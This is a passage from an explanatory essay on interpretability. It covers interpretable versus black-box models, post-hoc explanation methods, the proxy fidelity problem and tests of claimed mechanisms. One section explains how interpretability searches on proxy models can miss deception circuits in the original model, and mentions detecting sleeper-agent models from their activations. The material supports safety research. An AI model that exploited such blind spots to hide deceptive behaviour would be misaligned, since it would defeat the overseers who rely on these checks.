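The case for using interpretable models instead depends on how much accuracy they lose. Rudin finds that they often lose very little on tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team more, because they could then correct problems in the data. For predicting reoffending, three rules based on age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using more factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

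This is good evidence for bail decisions and probably for many loan decisions. It is much weaker for images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains. Nobody has a readable replacement for a large language model.

### Are linear models easy to understand?

If a linear model makes the decisions itself, its weights are its mechanism. (This isn't true of a network that calculates new weights for each input, because the steps that produce the weights remain hidden.) Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that even a true linear model may not be understandable, and distinguishes three things people might mean by the word "transparent":

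- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails this test, while a compact neural network might do better.
- *Decomposability*: every feature, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Heavily engineered features fail this test. Linear models often need such features to compete with deep networks, which can use nearly raw data.
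- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. Linear models do have an advantage here, since one can prove that training reaches a unique solution.

Lipton also warns that weights are fragile. The weight of vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age. Suppose 20% of vaccinated and 30% of unvaccinated high-risk people catch flu, while the rates for everyone else are 5% and 10%. If 80% of vaccinated people are high-risk but only 20% of unvaccinated people are, the overall rates are 17% for the vaccinated and 14% for the unvaccinated. A model will then give vaccination a positive weight if it omits risk status and a negative weight if it includes it.

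Both models' reasoning is still clear despite the change of sign. One adds to the predicted risk for vaccination, and the other subtracts from it. But reading the positive weight as the vaccine's effect would be a mistake, because that is a claim about the world rather than the model.

A model's size and obscure features affect whether people can follow its reasoning. This limits Rudin's proposal more than it contradicts it, because Rudin also recommends models with few, meaningful features and cites research showing that people can handle only about seven items at once.

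### Are linear summaries like the ideal gas law?

Critics have called explanations of black boxes "fool's gold". According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), they see these explanations as rationalizations that only make users feel they understand. In one study that seems to support this view, some methods produced reassuring explanations even for completely untrained models.

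Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, breaks the objection into three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the classifier, it predicts the classifier's output imperfectly, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same faults and still help people understand things. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it helps explain how sharing could evolve.

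Fleisher argues that LIME uses falsehoods in the same ways. It simplifies the classifier, marks features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and ignores large changes to focus on small ones. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This was worth knowing even though the classifier wasn't linear.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that distortions must be justified. A Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modelers later removed it. By contrast, physicists can add the interactions between molecules back into the gas law and confirm that they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature.

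Sullivan proposes similar tests for explanations. The *map* test requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the classifier. The *elimination* test requires the decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation leaves out as irrelevant are removed. Suppose someone explains the two-feature classifier's score at (1,1) as 3·x1, which leaves out x2. Removing x2 lowers the score from 3 to 1. The explanation passes the elimination test if the threshold is 0.75, because the label stays positive, but fails if the threshold is 2, because the label changes.

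LIME and SHAP don't do well by these standards. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and experiments in which researchers hid a classifier's most important feature from both methods. Fleisher concedes that methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare for now, and claims only that there is no objection in principle.

Fleisher seems to be right in principle, but the defense doesn't extend to the classifier's reasoning. Fleisher defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, meaning how a change in one thing changes another. A summary that passes both of Sullivan's tests gives this information about inputs and outputs. It supports the claim that the snow made a difference, but not that the network added a term for snow to a term for ears, because the lookup table and the multiplication would get identical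 results on both tests.

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that approximate explanations can help with this if researchers state the explanations' limits and test the resulting hypotheses. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, add that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model wouldn't show how the phenomenon works. Accuracy tests compare the model with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither shows whether the model's steps match the causes in the world. Showing that takes independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon.

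### The proxy fidelity problem

Researchers who study the internals of language models often analyze a *proxy*, a model that imitates the original but is easier to interpret, such as a replacement model built from transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes the *proxy fidelity problem*: two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so researchers need a way to tell whether a mechanism they find in the proxy also exists in the original.

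Inferring a classifier's reasoning from a linear proxy can lead a researcher to credit the classifier with a computation it doesn't perform or to miss one it does. Suppose the original is a lookup table and the proxy is x1 + 2·x3, where x3 is a learned feature that is active when x1 and x2 are both present. Because the proxy matches every score, a researcher might conclude that the original detects the combination and adds 2 for it, when it only looks up a stored score. If the original multiplies and the proxy is a lookup table, a researcher who searches the proxy for a multiplication will find none.

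The second kind of mistake poses the greater safety risk. The survey gives the example of researchers who search a proxy for "deception circuits" and find none. They can conclude only that they didn't find such a mechanism in the proxy. The original model might still deceive people through steps that the proxy replaced with different ones, or through a mechanism that is active only on inputs unlike those used to train the proxy.

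Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different methods. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoders replaced multi-step chains with sums of single steps that gave the same behavior. For example, if feature A activates B and B activates C, a proxy might show A activating both B and C directly. Switching off B would stop C in the original but not in the proxy, so someone relying on the proxy would miss a way to block C.

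Finding nothing in a proxy is still some evidence if the same search has succeeded elsewhere, for instance on models that researchers had trained to deceive. But a mechanism that arises by itself might look different from a planted one. Researchers can also examine the original model directly. The survey cites work in which researchers used internal activations to detect "sleeper agents", models with hidden deceptive behavior that standard behavioral tests can miss.

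### Testing a claim about mechanism

A claim about reasoning is easier to refute than to support. Adding x2 raises the two-feature classifier's score by 0 or 2. If the classifier added 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, the increase would always be 1, so these weights can't be the mechanism. When a proposed mechanism does predict the right responses, researchers still need to look inside the classifier to check it.

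One way is to change an internal value and see how the score responds. *Causal scrubbing* replaces internal values with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. Under the multiply-first hypothesis, the internal product is 0 for both (1,0) and (0,1), so copying the internal value from (0,1) while the program processes (1,0) should leave the score at 1. The last column of the table shows the score after this swap. For the ReLU network, the copied value is the output of the neuron that receives both features, and for the lookup table it is the choice of row.

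| Program | Score at (1,1) | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Score at (1,0) after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Add first | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU network | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 3 | None | 0 |

The swap distinguishes "multiply first" from "add first", which no input could do. But it doesn't distinguish "multiply first" from the ReLU network. Telling those two apart requires an ordinary input, such as (0.5, 0.5).

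Researchers also test whether a *circuit*, a set of connected components inside a network, is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. It is necessary if removing it weakens the behavior, and sufficient if it preserves the behavior when the rest of the network receives values from a different input. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior. The removal test can miss a mechanism that has a backup. For example, if two components both calculate the product and the network uses the larger result, removing either one changes nothing.

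A circuit can also perform the task even if the network doesn't use it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning, which removes parts of a network until a small circuit remains, can produce circuits that weren't in the original. Earlier work showed that similar techniques could perform well on vision tasks even with random weights, so running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check.

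Another safeguard is to fix the predictions in advance. The survey recommends that researchers first choose the model, layers, behavior and success criteria, then compare their method with simple alternatives such as random directions or individual neurons. This makes it harder to report only the examples that worked, or to pick the layers with the largest effect afterwards. However, a prediction made in advance can still be too easy. For example, all four programs pass the test that removing x2 from (1,1) lowers the score by 2, so passing it doesn't distinguish between them.

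A good test therefore uses a case where rival mechanisms would produce different results. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, point out that a classifier could tell zebras from salmon by either their bodies or their surroundings. More photographs of zebras on the savanna wouldn't show which it uses, but a photograph of a zebra in a river might. In *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer*, two small models had similar losses on ordinary test data (1.24 and 1.40), but in one comparison on sequences unlike the training data, the losses were 0.73 and 6.42.

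Such tests can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this limit by studying networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. These networks computed simple logical functions like exclusive-or. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and several algorithms passed tests of whether their steps corresponded causally to the network's internal values.

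Having several surviving explanations isn't always a problem, because some may describe the same process at different levels of detail. The survey leaves open whether researchers should expect a single correct description. It is a problem if the explanations disagree about something people need to know, such as which component to remove to stop a harmful behavior. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large language model, so researchers can't tell how many of them would also pass.
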